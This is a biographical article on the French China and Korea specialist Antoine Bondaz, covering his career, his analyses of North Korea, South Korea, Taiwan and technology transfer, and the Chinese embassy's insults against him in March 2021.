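# Antoine Bondaz, French specialist on China, Korea and Taiwan

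## Who is Antoine Bondaz, and how did he become a specialist on China and Korea?

Antoine Bondaz is a French political scientist who works on the foreign and security policy of China, Taiwan and the two Koreas. He became known as a researcher at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS), a Paris think tank on defence and security. He has since gone on leave from the FRS to work at the European Commission, in its advisory service IDEA. *Antoine Bondaz*, a profile on the website of the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, still listed him at the Commission in May 2026. He also teaches at Sciences Po, the Paris university of political science where he earned his doctorate. In March 2021 the Chinese embassy in Paris took the unusual step of publicly insulting him.

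Most public information about Bondaz's early years comes from Bondaz himself. On 29 March 2023 he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into foreign interference in French politics, and its chairman asked him how one writes a thesis on an authoritarian country. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 21* (2023), is the fullest account of his training. It is his own recollection and is imprecise about some dates, but the short biographies that various institutions have published mostly agree with it.

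### The FRS and the question of Taiwan

The FRS dates from 1998, according to *Foundation for Strategic Research*, a page by EUNPDC, a European network of non-proliferation institutes. FRS staff cover nuclear deterrence, missiles, arms control, space and the armed forces of particular regions. Bondaz told the deputies that it works mainly for the French state, above all for the armed forces and foreign ministries. They buy studies from it rather than subsidising it, and other think tanks can bid for the same contracts.

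Some of those studies require classified or confidential documents, and the foundation's statutes provide for this. Bondaz concluded that foreign services have more reason to approach an FRS researcher than a university colleague who never sees such papers or meets the people who write them. The FRS therefore warns its researchers about the risk, and they take precautions when they travel.

Taiwan, one of the places he studies for the FRS, has an unusual legal position. After losing the Chinese civil war, the Nationalist government of the Republic of China moved to the island in 1949, the same year the Communists founded the People's Republic on the mainland. The People's Republic claims Taiwan as a province but has never governed it, and the island has its own army, currency and elected president. France, like most countries, has diplomatic relations with Beijing and only unofficial ones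 with Taipei. People in Taiwan disagree about whether to keep this ambiguous position, declare a separate state or seek some union with the mainland.

Bondaz advises journalists to write "unification" and to avoid "reunification" and "rebel province", which he regards as the Chinese government's vocabulary. "Reunification" implies that Taiwan would be returning to a state it once belonged to, but the People's Republic has never ruled it.

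### A thesis on China's Korea policy

Bondaz studied in Bordeaux and abroad. He first went to China in 2008 and spent time at the French embassy there in 2010. Sciences Po then accepted him for a doctorate. He was living with his parents, who could not have afforded housing for him in Paris, and he told the deputies that he could not have written a thesis without funding.

The Direction générale de l'armement, the agency that buys France's weapons, funded Bondaz's doctorate. It was paying for about a hundred doctorates at the time, ninety-seven of them in subjects such as physics, chemistry and aeronautics. The other three were in the social sciences, and existed only because the minister's office had asked for them. Bondaz won one of the three with a project on Chinese foreign policy.

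Separate grants helped pay for the fieldwork for his thesis. The Institut des hautes études de défense nationale (IHEDN), a state institute that runs defence courses for officers and civilians, gave him roughly €1,000 to €1,500 a year for four years, enough each time for a plane ticket and part of a stay. Towards the end, the Fondation Pierre-Ledoux, which a former head of the bank Paribas endowed to promote international exchange, added a similar sum for a trip to China or South Korea. The grants came to roughly €5,000 to €7,500 in all.

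Bondaz complained that in the years when the armed forces paid for three theses in total on security, defence and international relations, the French state was also paying for two a year on Khmer archaeology. He had nothing against Khmer archaeology, but thought the ratio showed how little interest France had in understanding other countries' foreign policy. He acknowledged that funding had improved, with the armed forces ministry offering seven or eight doctoral grants a year by 2023.

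His supervisor was François Godement, one of the senior French scholars of China. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Francois Godement* describes him as a long-serving professor at the French institute of oriental languages who later taught at Sciences Po, advised the foreign ministry's planning staff and in 2005 founded Asia Centre, an independent research centre in Paris. Bondaz also worked there.

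The subject they settled on, China's policy towards the Korean peninsula, explains why Bondaz specialises in both China and Korea. China was then North Korea's only treaty ally and South Korea's largest trading partner, so studying its Korea policy meant learning a good deal about both Koreas. Bondaz went to Seoul before China, and Korean scholars recommended him to their Chinese counterparts. Those introductions let him meet almost every Chinese researcher he wanted to, on a topic he describes as sensitive. He says his thesis was the first at Sciences Po on Chinese foreign policy to use hundreds of Chinese-language articles.

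Bondaz was still finishing his doctorate in late 2014 and had just completed it in 2016. He received it with the highest honours, according to a biography by Normandie pour la Paix, a peace forum in Normandy.

While still a doctoral student, he was writing for a policy audience. In a short paper on French interests in Asia, Bondaz (2013) warned that France no longer had a "natural" place in the region and should not overstretch its forces. He wanted France to concentrate on the crises nearer home, in an arc beginning in Africa.

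### The end of interviews in China

During the last stage of his doctorate, Bondaz was at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing, a joint venture between an American think tank and a Chinese university. The centre served as a meeting place for the two countries, hosting conferences and other events when American officials visited. Bondaz told the Assemblée nationale that these events stopped from one day to the next at the end of 2014.

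He traces the change to rules and directives that the Chinese Communist Party adopted from the autumn of that year to limit Western influence. The best Chinese scholars found it much harder to get permission to travel to the United States, and could no longer count on being allowed to attend international conferences even inside China. For a foreign doctoral student, the most harmful rule concerned interviews. Bondaz had been able to meet alone with an official, an academic or a researcher close to a state institution, but now the Chinese people he interviewed always came in pairs and had to write a report on the meeting.

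French diplomats ran into the same rule. A Chinese scholar who talks to one of them has to record who the diplomat was, how long they spoke, what they discussed and which questions the diplomat asked. A scholar with a colleague listening and a report to write has every reason to repeat the official position, which a foreign researcher can read without an interview.

Bondaz concluded that researchers can no longer study Chinese foreign policy through interviews in China. He said in 2023 that useful material was also becoming scarcer in the Chinese media, and that China's largest database of academic and expert writing was closing to users abroad. The closure also affected officials in the French armed forces and foreign ministries, who had used the database to follow Chinese thinking.

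His sweeping claim fits his own kind of work best, because he needed people near the centre of power to speak frankly about a sensitive policy. A sociologist or a historian in China wants different things from different people, and Bondaz himself said that the value of a trip depends on the subject. But for political subjects, he argues that a Chinese visa is hardly worth protecting, since he could go to Beijing and learn nothing there that he could not learn from abroad. Many of his colleagues resist this conclusion, and some, he said, avoid criticising China because they are afraid of losing their visas.

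### Two invitations from the Party

Bondaz still had some access to China. In 2016, just after finishing his thesis, he took part in two visitor programmes for promising young foreigners. The official hosts were two bodies, one for "friendly contact" with foreigners and the other for "international understanding". Bondaz told the deputies that anyone who works on China knows these bodies are fronts for the Party's international department and its United Front department, which tries to win over or neutralise people outside the Party. He was delighted to go because he could watch an influence operation from the inside.

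He was the only French guest on either trip. The guests on the first were European and American researchers, several of whom did not work on China. On the second, he travelled with young European politicians, including members of parliament from Germany, Italy and Poland. One of the Italians, from the Five Star Movement, later became a state secretary at the Italian foreign ministry, which suggests that someone had chosen the guests carefully. Bondaz said he had always wondered how he came to be invited.

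Bondaz has described how China courts foreign visitors with flattery. At 26 or 27, he was in the Great Hall of the People with a vice-chairman of China's parliament, and he felt important. He says the hosts hint to visitors that China listens to them in a way their own country does not. In his view, such flattery influences researchers and politicians more often than money does. He added that Taiwan and the United States also receive foreign parliamentarians very well, and his biographies list similar invitations from the governments of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and the United States.

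### From Asia Centre to the FRS

Bondaz began his think-tank career at Godement's Asia Centre, where his work overlapped with his doctorate. According to La Vie des idées' *Antoine Bondaz*, he launched and co-wrote *Korea Analysis*, a quarterly on Korean affairs. For the second issue, Asia Centre's *Korea Analysis 2* (March 2014), he interviewed the South Korean political scientist Hahm Chaibong about who should pay for the American alliance. At Asia Centre he also ran the China Observatory, a research contract for the armed forces ministry.

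According to his author profile in La Vie des idées, Bondaz spent time at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Korea University in Seoul and, more unusually, the Institute of Disarmament and Peace in North Korea.

From 2017 to 2019 he was a special adviser at the European Parliament, where he worked for the chairman of its delegation for relations with the Korean peninsula. He had joined the FRS by May 2018, when he spoke to a committee of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. The assembly's speaker page for that event, *BONDAZ Antoine*, lists both jobs and mentions many meetings with North Korean officials in the track 1.5 format, in which officials and outside experts talk informally.

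At the FRS he built up two programmes, one on Korea and one on Taiwan. He was directing both by June 2021, when he published *Chine/Corée du Sud* (Bondaz, 2021), on the strained relations between Beijing and Seoul. The Korea Foundation, a South Korean public body, partly funds the Korea programme, and the FRS website discloses this at his insistence. He also headed an Indo-Pacific observatory for the armed forces ministry, which dealt with multilateralism in the region, according to a biography by RAS-NSA, a Canadian network of security researchers. All three involve China, although none has it in its title, and the China Observatory was part of his earlier job.

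The armed forces ministry has helped fund nearly every stage of Bondaz's career. Its procurement agency paid for his thesis, and the ministry commissioned both observatories and is among the main customers of the FRS. This funding is relevant when reading his work on defence, but it does not make him a government spokesman. Few other institutions in France were paying for this kind of work, and he has complained about that for years.

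### Teaching

Bondaz teaches two courses at Sciences Po, both of which he proposed himself. One is on China's foreign and security policy, and the other, "Demystifying North Korea", is a kind of introduction to North Korean studies. He told the Assemblée nationale that France had no research seminar on Chinese foreign policy or on China's military, while one Paris graduate school, the École des hautes études en sciences sociales, ran a hundred seminars a year on other aspects of China.

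Many of his students are Chinese. People sometimes point out that a student belongs to the Communist Youth League, and he says he does not change the course to suit the audience. He says Party members have thanked him after class for giving the Chinese view alongside other countries'. He also lectures to officers and officials at the École de Guerre (the French staff college), the NATO Defence College and the IHEDN, which once paid for his plane tickets.

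### At the European Commission

IDEA stands for Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action. The European Commission's *Inspire, Debate, Engage and Accelerate Action* describes it as an in-house advisory service that reports directly to the Commission's president. The service supplies ideas and forecasts, keeps in touch with think tanks and universities, and works on Europe's place in the world, among other subjects.

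In 2023 it set up fellowships to bring China specialists to Brussels. Political scientists welcomed the effort to learn more about China but warned that it might reduce academic cooperation, according to Research Professional News' *Experts welcome Commission's new engagement with China topics*. The German researcher Tim Rühlig, an early fellow, was seconded to IDEA from November 2023 to July 2024, according to Bruegel's *Tim Rühlig*.

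Bondaz may have come by the same route, but public descriptions of his post do not call him a China fellow. He had moved to the Commission by 20 October 2025, when he gave an online talk on Europe's China policy hosted by JIIA (2025), a foreign-policy institute in Tokyo, which introduced him as an adviser there. In April of that year, a list of contributors from the Jacques Delors Institute (2025) still described him as a research fellow and director of the Taiwan programme, which suggests that he moved between April and October. This is weak evidence, because someone on leave keeps his old title, and JIIA's announcement also listed him as an FRS research fellow. Nothing public since May 2026 shows that he has returned to the FRS.

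## What has he argued about Korea, China, Taiwan and technology?

Bondaz broadened his work from the subject of his thesis to the two Koreas themselves, France's role in Asia, Taiwan and sensitive technology. In much of this work, he argues that the leaders of China and North Korea care most about keeping their regimes in power, and that foreign governments misjudge them by assuming otherwise.

### China's stake in North Korea

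Bondaz's thesis, defended in December 2015, covers China's Korea policy from 2009 to 2014. In those years North Korea tested two nuclear devices and shelled a South Korean island, and China continued to protect the North. Bondaz later described China and North Korea as mutual hostages. In 2021, citing his thesis, he wrote that North Korea needs China to avoid collapse and that China needs it not to collapse. On this view, China has less leverage than its economic weight suggests because its leaders will not apply pressure that might bring down the regime.

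Bondaz was already reasoning this way as a doctoral student. In *La pensée stratégique des deux Corées*, a late 2013 note for IRSEM, the research institute of the French armed forces ministry, he called stability on the peninsula China's main interest there since the late 1950s. Chinese officials had just hardened their language after North Korea's third nuclear test, but he doubted that their policy had changed and suspected that the tougher language was a gesture towards Washington.

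Events over the next few years mostly supported his view. China voted for much tougher United Nations sanctions in 2016 and 2017. But Xi Jinping met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, five times in the fifteen months from March 2018, and according to Bondaz, China overlooked breaches of the sanctions and supported lifting some of them.

He was wrong about Russia, as most people would have been in 2013. He discounted it because it had no political plan for the peninsula. In 2024 Vladimir Putin and Kim signed a mutual defence treaty, and North Korean soldiers went to fight against Ukraine. North Korea now has a second protector and depends less on China.

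### Why North Korea keeps its weapons

In the IRSEM note, Bondaz argued that North Korea's leaders, commonly portrayed as irrational, had a clear aim, which was to deter anyone from overthrowing them. He pointed out that they had written their nuclear status into the constitution in 2012 and wanted the same tacit acceptance as a nuclear power that Israel, India and Pakistan had, whereas many analysts in the 2000s had thought they were building a bomb to bargain it away.

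He also doubted that North Korea had developed the weapons for profit, arguing that there was no official proof it had exported nuclear technology. This was too generous, because American officials had said publicly in 2008 that North Korea helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

In the note, Bondaz argued that two attacks in 2010, the sinking of the corvette *Cheonan* and the shelling of Yeonpyeong island, changed South Korean strategy more than the North's nuclear bomb did. Northern artillery could already devastate Seoul, so the bomb added less to the danger than outsiders supposed. After 2010, the South Korean government planned to answer any new attack by striking the commanders and supporting forces as well as the unit that fired.

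Bondaz called the debate over whether South Korea should acquire nuclear weapons a false one because the government firmly opposed the idea, although a poll had found more than 60% of the public in favour. The debate has continued, though. President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the possibility in January 2023, then settled for closer consultation with Washington on nuclear planning.

By 2017 Bondaz had changed his mind about which motive mattered most in North Korea. *L'avenir de la Corée du Nord* (Morillot and Bondaz, 2017) is a lecture he gave with Juliette Morillot, a writer on Korea, at the Institut Diderot, a Paris think tank that published it in 2018. Morillot described the country from the inside, and Bondaz addressed the nuclear question. North Korea had just fired a missile that could in theory reach all of the continental United States.

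Bondaz still accepted that the weapons deterred an invasion, but North Korea had deterred one for sixty years without them, because its artillery could reach Seoul and the 25 million people there. He now gave more importance to domestic politics. Kim had come to power at 28, barely known to his own people, after a hurried three-year succession. Propaganda presented the bomb as his father's revolutionary legacy, which strengthened the family's claim to rule, justified the population's sacrifices and made Kim the nation's protector. Giving it up would mean admitting that three generations of leaders had been wrong. Negotiators would therefore have to offer what Bondaz called guarantees of political legitimacy, as well as a promise not to invade.

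It is a persuasive account of why disarmament talks fail, but it is hard to turn into policy because it is unclear how a foreign government could guarantee Kim's legitimacy at home. Bondaz thought sanctions were indispensable but insufficient, and that preventive strikes would miss some of the weapons and invite retaliation against Seoul or Tokyo. As a realistic first step, he proposed a freeze on the number and quality of the weapons. Kim had announced that his nuclear force was complete, so he could stop testing without appearing to back down.

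Kim did announce a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018. But he accepted no inspectors and no limit on making more warheads, so this was much less than the freeze Bondaz had in mind. North Korea fired intercontinental missiles again in 2022. Bondaz had also told his audience that the North was refusing to deal with Seoul, but that this could change. Within weeks Kim offered talks and sent athletes to the Winter Olympics in the South.

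### The lesson of Kaesong

Bondaz had already considered how far South Korea could improve relations with a nuclear-armed North Korea in *Kaesong entre deux Corées*, an essay of November 2016. His test case was Kaesong, an industrial park just inside North Korea where southern firms employed northern workers. He criticised the South Korean government for closing it that February in response to North Korean nuclear and missile tests.

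The park opened in 2004 with fifteen small companies, which paid about a fifth of the South Korean minimum wage, and it eventually employed about 50,000 North Koreans. It stayed open after the attacks of 2010. Defenders hoped it would expose the workers to South Korean ideas and a market economy. Critics answered that the regime kept much of the wages, an estimated $20 million to $100 million a year.

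Bondaz argued that South Korean leaders had gradually tied together two separate aims, better relations with North Korea and its disarmament, and risked achieving neither. He saw separating them again as the only way to improve relations, "even temporarily". He acknowledged that the earlier policy of unconditional engagement had not worked. Progressive governments had sent the North nearly $7 billion in aid over ten years, but it tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

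Moon Jae-in, who became president in 2017, tried something close to this advice and held three summits with Kim in 2018. When Kim's talks with Donald Trump broke down in 2019, so did inter-Korean relations. Bondaz later acknowledged that the North had concluded that sanctions and American pressure prevented Seoul from making the concessions Pyongyang wanted. South Korea can separate the two questions in its own policy, but it cannot deliver much to the North unless the United States separates them too.

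### South Korea between Beijing and Washington

South Korea depends on the United States for protection and on China for trade. In *Chine/Corée du Sud*, a 2021 article in the journal *Politique étrangère*, Bondaz asked how much longer it could avoid choosing between them. He described both China and South Korea as frustrated, China because it could not detach South Korea from the American alliance, and South Korea because it could not persuade China to put more pressure on North Korea.

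He started with trade between China and South Korea, which overtook China's trade with North Korea in 1985, seven years before Beijing and Seoul established diplomatic relations. That trade grew from $6 billion in 1992 to almost $300 billion in 2019. But the political relationship progressed unevenly, and cooled when the conservative Lee Myung-bak took office in 2008 and strengthened the alliance with Washington.

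When Park Geun-hye became president in 2013, she hoped that friendship with China would lead it to press Kim to disarm. Xi hoped that the friendship would weaken South Korea's alliance with the United States and keep the country from joining military cooperation with Japan. In 2015, Park was the only leader of an American ally to attend the commemorations in Beijing of the end of the Second World War. After North Korea tested another bomb in January 2016, Xi refused any contact with her for a month.

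That July South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down missiles. Chinese officials objected that its radar could weaken their own nuclear deterrent. They punished South Korea economically without admitting it, citing safety rules and routine inspections. Bondaz put the cost at nearly $10 billion a year, more than 0.5% of the country's output. Tourist visits fell 66% in June 2017. Moon tried to ease the dispute by ruling out further THAAD deployments and a military alliance with Japan, but the Chinese government lifted none of its measures during his state visit that December.

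Moon still needed China's goodwill for his diplomacy with the North, so his government said little about Hong Kong and stayed out of joint statements on human rights in China. Bondaz called this a tightrope walker's policy and gave several reasons it was becoming harder. Talks with the North had stalled, so staying silent was less useful. Companies were moving trade and investment to Vietnam and its neighbours, partly to reduce their exposure to Chinese sanctions. Joe Biden's administration was also easier to work with than Trump's, which had demanded a 600% increase in what Seoul paid towards American troops. Bondaz had already written about these payments in *Korea Analysis* in 2014.

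His most telling evidence was public opinion. The share of South Koreans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 37% in 2015 to 75% in 2020. Young people were more hostile than their elders, unlike in France or the United States. Disputes that look trivial from abroad, such as those over Chinese claims about kimchi and traditional Korean dress, added to the resentment. Young men had also swung heavily to the conservatives in a recent mayoral election in Seoul. Bondaz predicted that a conservative victory in the 2022 presidential election could repeat the turn of 2008, and might take it further, because a president facing a hostile parliament would concentrate on foreign policy.

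Yoon, a conservative, won in March 2022 and faced a progressive majority in parliament. He moved closer to Washington and in 2023 agreed to regular military cooperation with the United States and Japan, which China had hoped to prevent. The forecast was good, but Yoon won by less than one percentage point in a campaign largely about domestic issues, so anger at China may not have decided the election. The shift toward Washington also depended on who was president. Yoon lost the presidency in 2025 after trying to impose martial law, and his progressive successor, Lee Jae-myung, set about repairing relations with Beijing.

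Bondaz ended the article by recommending Europe as a partner, since it had the same double dependence to a lesser degree. South Korea was the only country to have signed agreements with the EU on trade, political cooperation and crisis management, but he thought neither side had made much use of them.

### Why China and Russia draw together

Bondaz told the Assemblée nationale in 2023 that if he ran China, he too would want it to become the world's leading power. He worries instead about how its leaders define security. Chinese official texts divide national security into fifteen dimensions and put political security first, which in practice means the Communist Party's hold on power. A government with that priority has a reason to discredit liberal democracy abroad, since successful democracies weaken its case for one-party rule at home.

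He explains China's closeness to Russia in the same way, as a rapprochement between two regimes that serves the Russian regime but not Russia. So a foreign government that hopes to pull Moscow away from Beijing by appealing to Russia's national interest will fail if Russia's leaders care more about staying in power.

He draws on Chinese doctrine, which is weak evidence of how Russian leaders think. The two countries also have ordinary reasons to get on, including a long border and trade in oil and gas. Similar regimes do not always become friends. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries were communist. The argument is more convincing as an account of shared fear than of natural affinity.

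He is wary of treating each Chinese move as a sudden change. When China helped broker the March 2023 agreement between Iran and Saudi Arabia, he pointed out that it had kept a special envoy in the Middle East since 2002 and had hosted talks between Israelis and Palestinians in 2017.

### France in Asia

Bondaz's view of France's role in Asia has changed. His 2013 paper *Intérêts stratégiques de la France en Asie de l'Est* warned against overstretching French forces and argued that France had neither the means nor the interest to attempt its own "pivot" to Asia, like the United States. He wrote that France should act as a mediator, take no side in the South China Sea disputes and never appear to be containing China. He also wanted France to deepen its partnership with Beijing, invest heavily in relations with South Korea, Indonesia and Vietnam, and grant North Korea diplomatic recognition.

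Eight years later he was far more confident and did not repeat the warning about overstretch. *France in the Indo-Pacific* (Bondaz, 2021), an essay for the online magazine *9DashLine*, praised the French government's new regional strategy as unmatched in Europe. He now called France a "resident power", with more than 1.6 million citizens in its Indo-Pacific territories and three-quarters of its maritime economic zone in the region. He cited approvingly the dispatch of three Rafale fighters to French Polynesia in under forty hours.

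The difference is partly geographical, since the 2013 paper dealt with East Asia, where France has no territory, and the later essay covered the Indian and Pacific Oceans, where it has several territories. He still insisted that the strategy was not directed against China, and still wanted closer ties with South Korea, Indonesia and Vietnam. He complained that the armed forces ministry had acted first and made the policy look too military, and he proposed joint work on forests, fishing and climate.

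Bondaz's essay appeared on 14 September 2021 and listed a contract for twelve submarines among the achievements of France's partnership with Australia. The next day Australia announced AUKUS, a security pact with Britain and the United States, and dropped the French submarines. In *France in the Indo-Pacific*, a report for the Paris institute Ifri, Bachelier and Pajon (2023) concluded that the pact had exposed a gap between France's ambitions and its operational commitment, and recommended more realistic aims. Bondaz had said something similar in 2013.

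The deployment of North Korean troops to Russia has since disproved another claim in his earlier paper, that Asia had no security interest in Europe. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's Indo-Pacific strategy* (2025) acknowledges that the two regions' security problems now affect each other.

### Taiwan

Bondaz started the FRS programme on Taiwan in 2020. In an FRS paper of March 2021 he presented the island as a diplomatic power in its own right. Later that year he supported the claim by pointing out that Taiwan had 111 diplomatic posts abroad, more than Sweden or Israel, although only fourteen states recognised it. He argued that recognition by other states is only one part of sovereignty, and that Taiwan plainly governs itself. He expected the number of formal allies to keep falling, and Honduras switched to Beijing in 2023, followed by Nauru in 2024.

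His economic argument is based on what Europe would lose in a war over Taiwan. The EU was the largest foreign investor there, holding about a quarter of the total stock, and more than 15,000 EU citizens lived on the island. Fighting would probably draw in the United States and perhaps Japan, and would disrupt supply chains worldwide. He concluded that Europeans should help deter China from using force by making clear beforehand that its losses would be too great. European governments had begun to speak publicly about peace in the strait, and he considered this a timid start. Statements are easy to make, but a credible threat would require European governments to accept losses in their own trade with China.

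He wanted France to mention Taiwan in its Indo-Pacific strategy. The 2021 version left the island out, although the EU's strategy included it. He also supported Taiwanese participation in bodies such as the World Health Organization and Interpol, whose rules allow participants that are not recognised states. In the *9DashLine* essay, Bondaz suggested cooperating with Taiwan on uncontroversial problems such as plastic in the oceans. France could do all of this without recognising Taiwan.

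After returning from China in April 2023, Emmanuel Macron said Europeans should not get caught up in crises that were not theirs, which caused alarm in Taipei and Washington. In *Unwelcome Presidential Remarks, but a Clear and Unchanged French Position* (2023), written for a Taiwanese think tank, Bondaz criticised the remarks but said French policy had not changed. Macron had since repeated that France supported the status quo and a peaceful settlement. Bondaz was right about the policy, but the deterrence he recommends depends on what Chinese leaders expect France to do, and a president's offhand remarks affect those expectations.

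### Chips and universities

Taiwan also matters to Europe because of semiconductors. In late 2021 Bondaz called secure supply chains an ideal subject for EU-Taiwan cooperation. He noted that Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner for industry, had spoken to the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC but had not visited Taiwan when he toured Washington, Tokyo and Seoul to discuss chips. TSMC has since invested in a factory in Dresden. Chips made up about 23% of Taiwan's exports to the EU in 2024, according to Institut Montaigne's *Relations UE-Taiwan et semi-conducteurs*.

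He also urged the EU to prepare for economic coercion after China restricted trade with Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office there under its own name. He had seen China use the same method in the THAAD dispute. The EU adopted a law against such coercion in 2023.

Bondaz is concerned about what France may be giving away through university partnerships with China. He told the Assemblée nationale that the "seven sons of national defence", the seven Chinese universities that train arms engineers, had many partnerships with French institutions. He said that one of them, the aeronautics university Beihang in Beijing, had more double master's degrees with France than with any other country. He thought China saw continental Europe as the weak point, because English-speaking countries were closing off sensitive cooperation and Japan had long been careful. He did not tell the deputies how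 many of the partnerships involved military technology, or cite a case in which one had leaked it.

France already protects sensitive research through a scheme known as PPST. Bondaz wants the state to give it more money and staff who know China. Searching applications for suspicious keywords is not enough, he said, because Chinese organisations may use false names. Someone has to identify each institution and trace its links to the armed forces, which is slow and tiring work. He also wants the domestic intelligence service to visit researchers and explain the risks with concrete examples, although many French academics refuse to talk to its officers.

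He opposes ending all scientific cooperation with China or shutting out Chinese students. He wants the stricter checks only in sensitive and strategic fields.

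## What happened between Bondaz and the Chinese embassy in March 2021?

Alain Richard, a French senator and former defence minister, planned to lead a delegation to Taiwan in the summer of 2021. He chaired the Senate's France-Taiwan friendship group and had led delegations there in 2015 and 2018. The Chinese ambassador in Paris, Lu Shaye, tried to stop the trip, and Bondaz objected on Twitter. Within just over a week, the embassy had insulted Bondaz twice and the French foreign ministry had summoned Lu.

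### A letter to a senator

Lu had read about the trip on the friendship group's website. The senators wanted to learn how Taiwan had contained COVID-19. Richard received Lu's letter on 18 February, according to Taiwan News. Lu told him that the visit would threaten the status quo between Beijing and Taipei and encourage supporters of Taiwanese independence, and asked him to avoid all official contact with the Taiwanese authorities.

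The French news outlet La Lettre A revealed the letter on Monday 15 March, and Bondaz reacted the same day. In the translation printed by the Taipei Times (2021), he called the letter an unacceptable interference in France's democratic institutions and wrote that "our senators are free to meet with whomever they see fit". He added that an ambassador had no business telling elected officials what to do.

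On Tuesday Lu made the letter public and called it a "righteous act" in defence of China's territory. On Wednesday a French foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that members of parliament decide freely where they travel and whom they meet. Taiwan News noted that she did not comment on whether the trip would break France's one-China policy. Richard wrote to the embassy that he still intended to go.

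Bondaz welcomed the ministry's answer and then taunted the embassy on Twitter with "Un gros, gros bisous à vous ainsi qu'à vos trolls" ("a big, big kiss to you and your trolls").

### "Petite frappe"

On Friday 19 March the embassy's official account answered him with two words, *petite frappe*, which means a small-time criminal or young street tough and has no exact English equivalent. The South China Morning Post's *China's embassy in Paris attacks 'mad dogs' and defends Wolf Warriors* translates it as "little thug", and AFP's *Paris slams China's ambassador for "thug" rant* (2021) uses both "little thug" and "small-time hoodlum". The Chinese state-run tabloid Global Times used "little rascal", which sounds more like scolding a child. Some independent outlets also used "rascal", so the milder word does not always show sympathy for the embassy.

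Lu had blocked Bondaz on Twitter more than a year earlier, according to Chinascope's *China's Warrior Diplomacy Reappeared*, a summary of French press coverage. Bondaz told the Assemblée nationale in 2023 that he learned of the insult when a French diplomat called and told him to look at a screenshot. He laughed, thinking it was fake. He then replied publicly that insulting researchers instead of arguing with them was a sign of weakness.

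French politicians from several parties supported Bondaz. Raphaël Glucksmann, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, wanted the government to summon Lu and threaten to expel him if he did it again, according to Apple Daily's *Chinese embassy faces backlash after calling French academic a 'little rascal'* (2021). Bondaz said the insult would not affect his work, but he feared politicians and journalists might be targeted next.

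On Saturday evening Bondaz appeared on the television talk show *C dans l'air* to discuss another subject and was unexpectedly asked about the insult. He said that the embassy had behaved inappropriately and had not attacked his work, and that Lu, who held the rank of vice-minister, should not have let it happen. Bondaz believes the embassy escalated because he stood up to it.

### Mad hyenas

The embassy published a long statement on Sunday 21 March titled *Une discussion démocratique sur la liberté d'expression* ("A democratic discussion on freedom of expression"). It did not name Bondaz, but referred to a "so-called China expert" and described the Friday tweet as a legitimate counter-attack. The embassy mainly argued that free speech gave it as much right to hit back as Bondaz had to provoke it, and that being a scholar did not make him sacred.

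The embassy went on to defend the combative style that journalists call wolf-warrior diplomacy. According to *Sanctions + China-France + EU-US-NATO talks*, a briefing by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, the embassy said that Chinese diplomats should be friendly to friends and "struggle" against the wicked, and that the days of "lamb diplomacy" were over. If there really were wolf warriors, the embassy wrote, it was because there were too many "mad hyenas", including some who dressed up as researchers.

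Many newspapers reported that the embassy had called Bondaz a mad hyena. The original sentence, quoted in full in *La diplomatie des « loups guerriers »* (Brugier, 2021), is in the plural and also covers hostile media, although the embassy obviously had Bondaz in mind. Some English reports have "mad dogs". Bondaz told the deputies that Lu himself later explained that the Chinese word was *fenggou*, "mad dog", but that he thought this would be too kind in French because the French are so fond of dogs.

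### Sanctions and a summons

On Monday 22 March the quarrel became part of a much larger dispute when the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and a public security body over the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. The United States, Britain and Canada acted at the same time. Within hours, the Chinese government retaliated with sanctions on ten Europeans and four organisations. Bondaz was not on its list, which included Glucksmann, MERICS and the German researcher Adrian Zenz, who had written about the detention of Uyghurs.

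The French foreign ministry condemned both the embassy's insults and the sanctions in one statement, which the blog Taimocracy (2021) reproduced in English in *20210322:法國外交部因侮辱與威脅法國議員,召見中國大使*. The ministry objected to the "insults and threats" against parliamentarians and a French researcher, and reminded the embassy of its duties under the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty on how diplomats must behave. It also condemned the sanctions, especially those against Glucksmann, and announced that it would summon Lu.

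The insult to Bondaz was only one reason for the summons. The Dutch government summoned the Chinese ambassador the same day over the sanctions alone, so France would probably have summoned Lu even if nobody had insulted Bondaz. But the French ministry put the embassy's conduct first, and its complaint covered the pressure on the senators as well as the treatment of Bondaz.

Lu did not go to the ministry on Monday. The embassy cited "scheduling issues" and said he would go on Tuesday to discuss the EU sanctions and Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post's *France summons Chinese envoy Lu Shaye over threats and insults*. This made the reprimand sound like a meeting where Lu would raise his own complaints. Clément Beaune, France's Europe minister, said on the radio that neither France nor Europe was a "doormat" and that ambassadors come when a ministry summons them.

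On Tuesday morning Bertrand Lortholary, the ministry's director for Asia, received Lu. *France rebukes China envoy over 'unacceptable' tweets*, in The New Arab, reports that Lortholary told Lu the embassy's methods and tone went beyond what is commonly accepted from any embassy. A French official told the Reuters journalist Irish that Lu was "visibly shocked" by such directness and tried to change the subject to Taiwan, according to *France summons Chinese envoy over 'unacceptable' insults*. These details come from French officials who spoke anonymously and had an interest in making their side look firm.

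The next day, trade minister Franck Riester repeated the government's criticism in the Senate, saying that France could not tolerate attempts to intimidate elected representatives, researchers or the media, according to *Insults have no place in Franco-Chinese relations, says Minister* (French Embassy in the UK, 2021). He also pointed out that the EU had not adopted sanctions against China for thirty years.

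### Who provoked whom?

In *The Chinese Embassy calls him 'little rascal', is that wrong?* (2021), a commentator at the Chinese state tabloid Global Times defended the embassy. The writer asked whether Bondaz's kiss to the trolls was "scholarly language", called him an attention-seeker who was profiting from the row, and suggested "academic rascal" was a fair description. More seriously, the writer argued that French parliamentarians belong to the French state, so the Chinese government cannot treat their visits to Taiwan as it would an ordinary citizen's.

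Tian Dewen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a similar argument in China Daily (2021). He called the one-China policy the foundation of the relationship and wanted the French government to tell the French public that Richard's trip would do harm.

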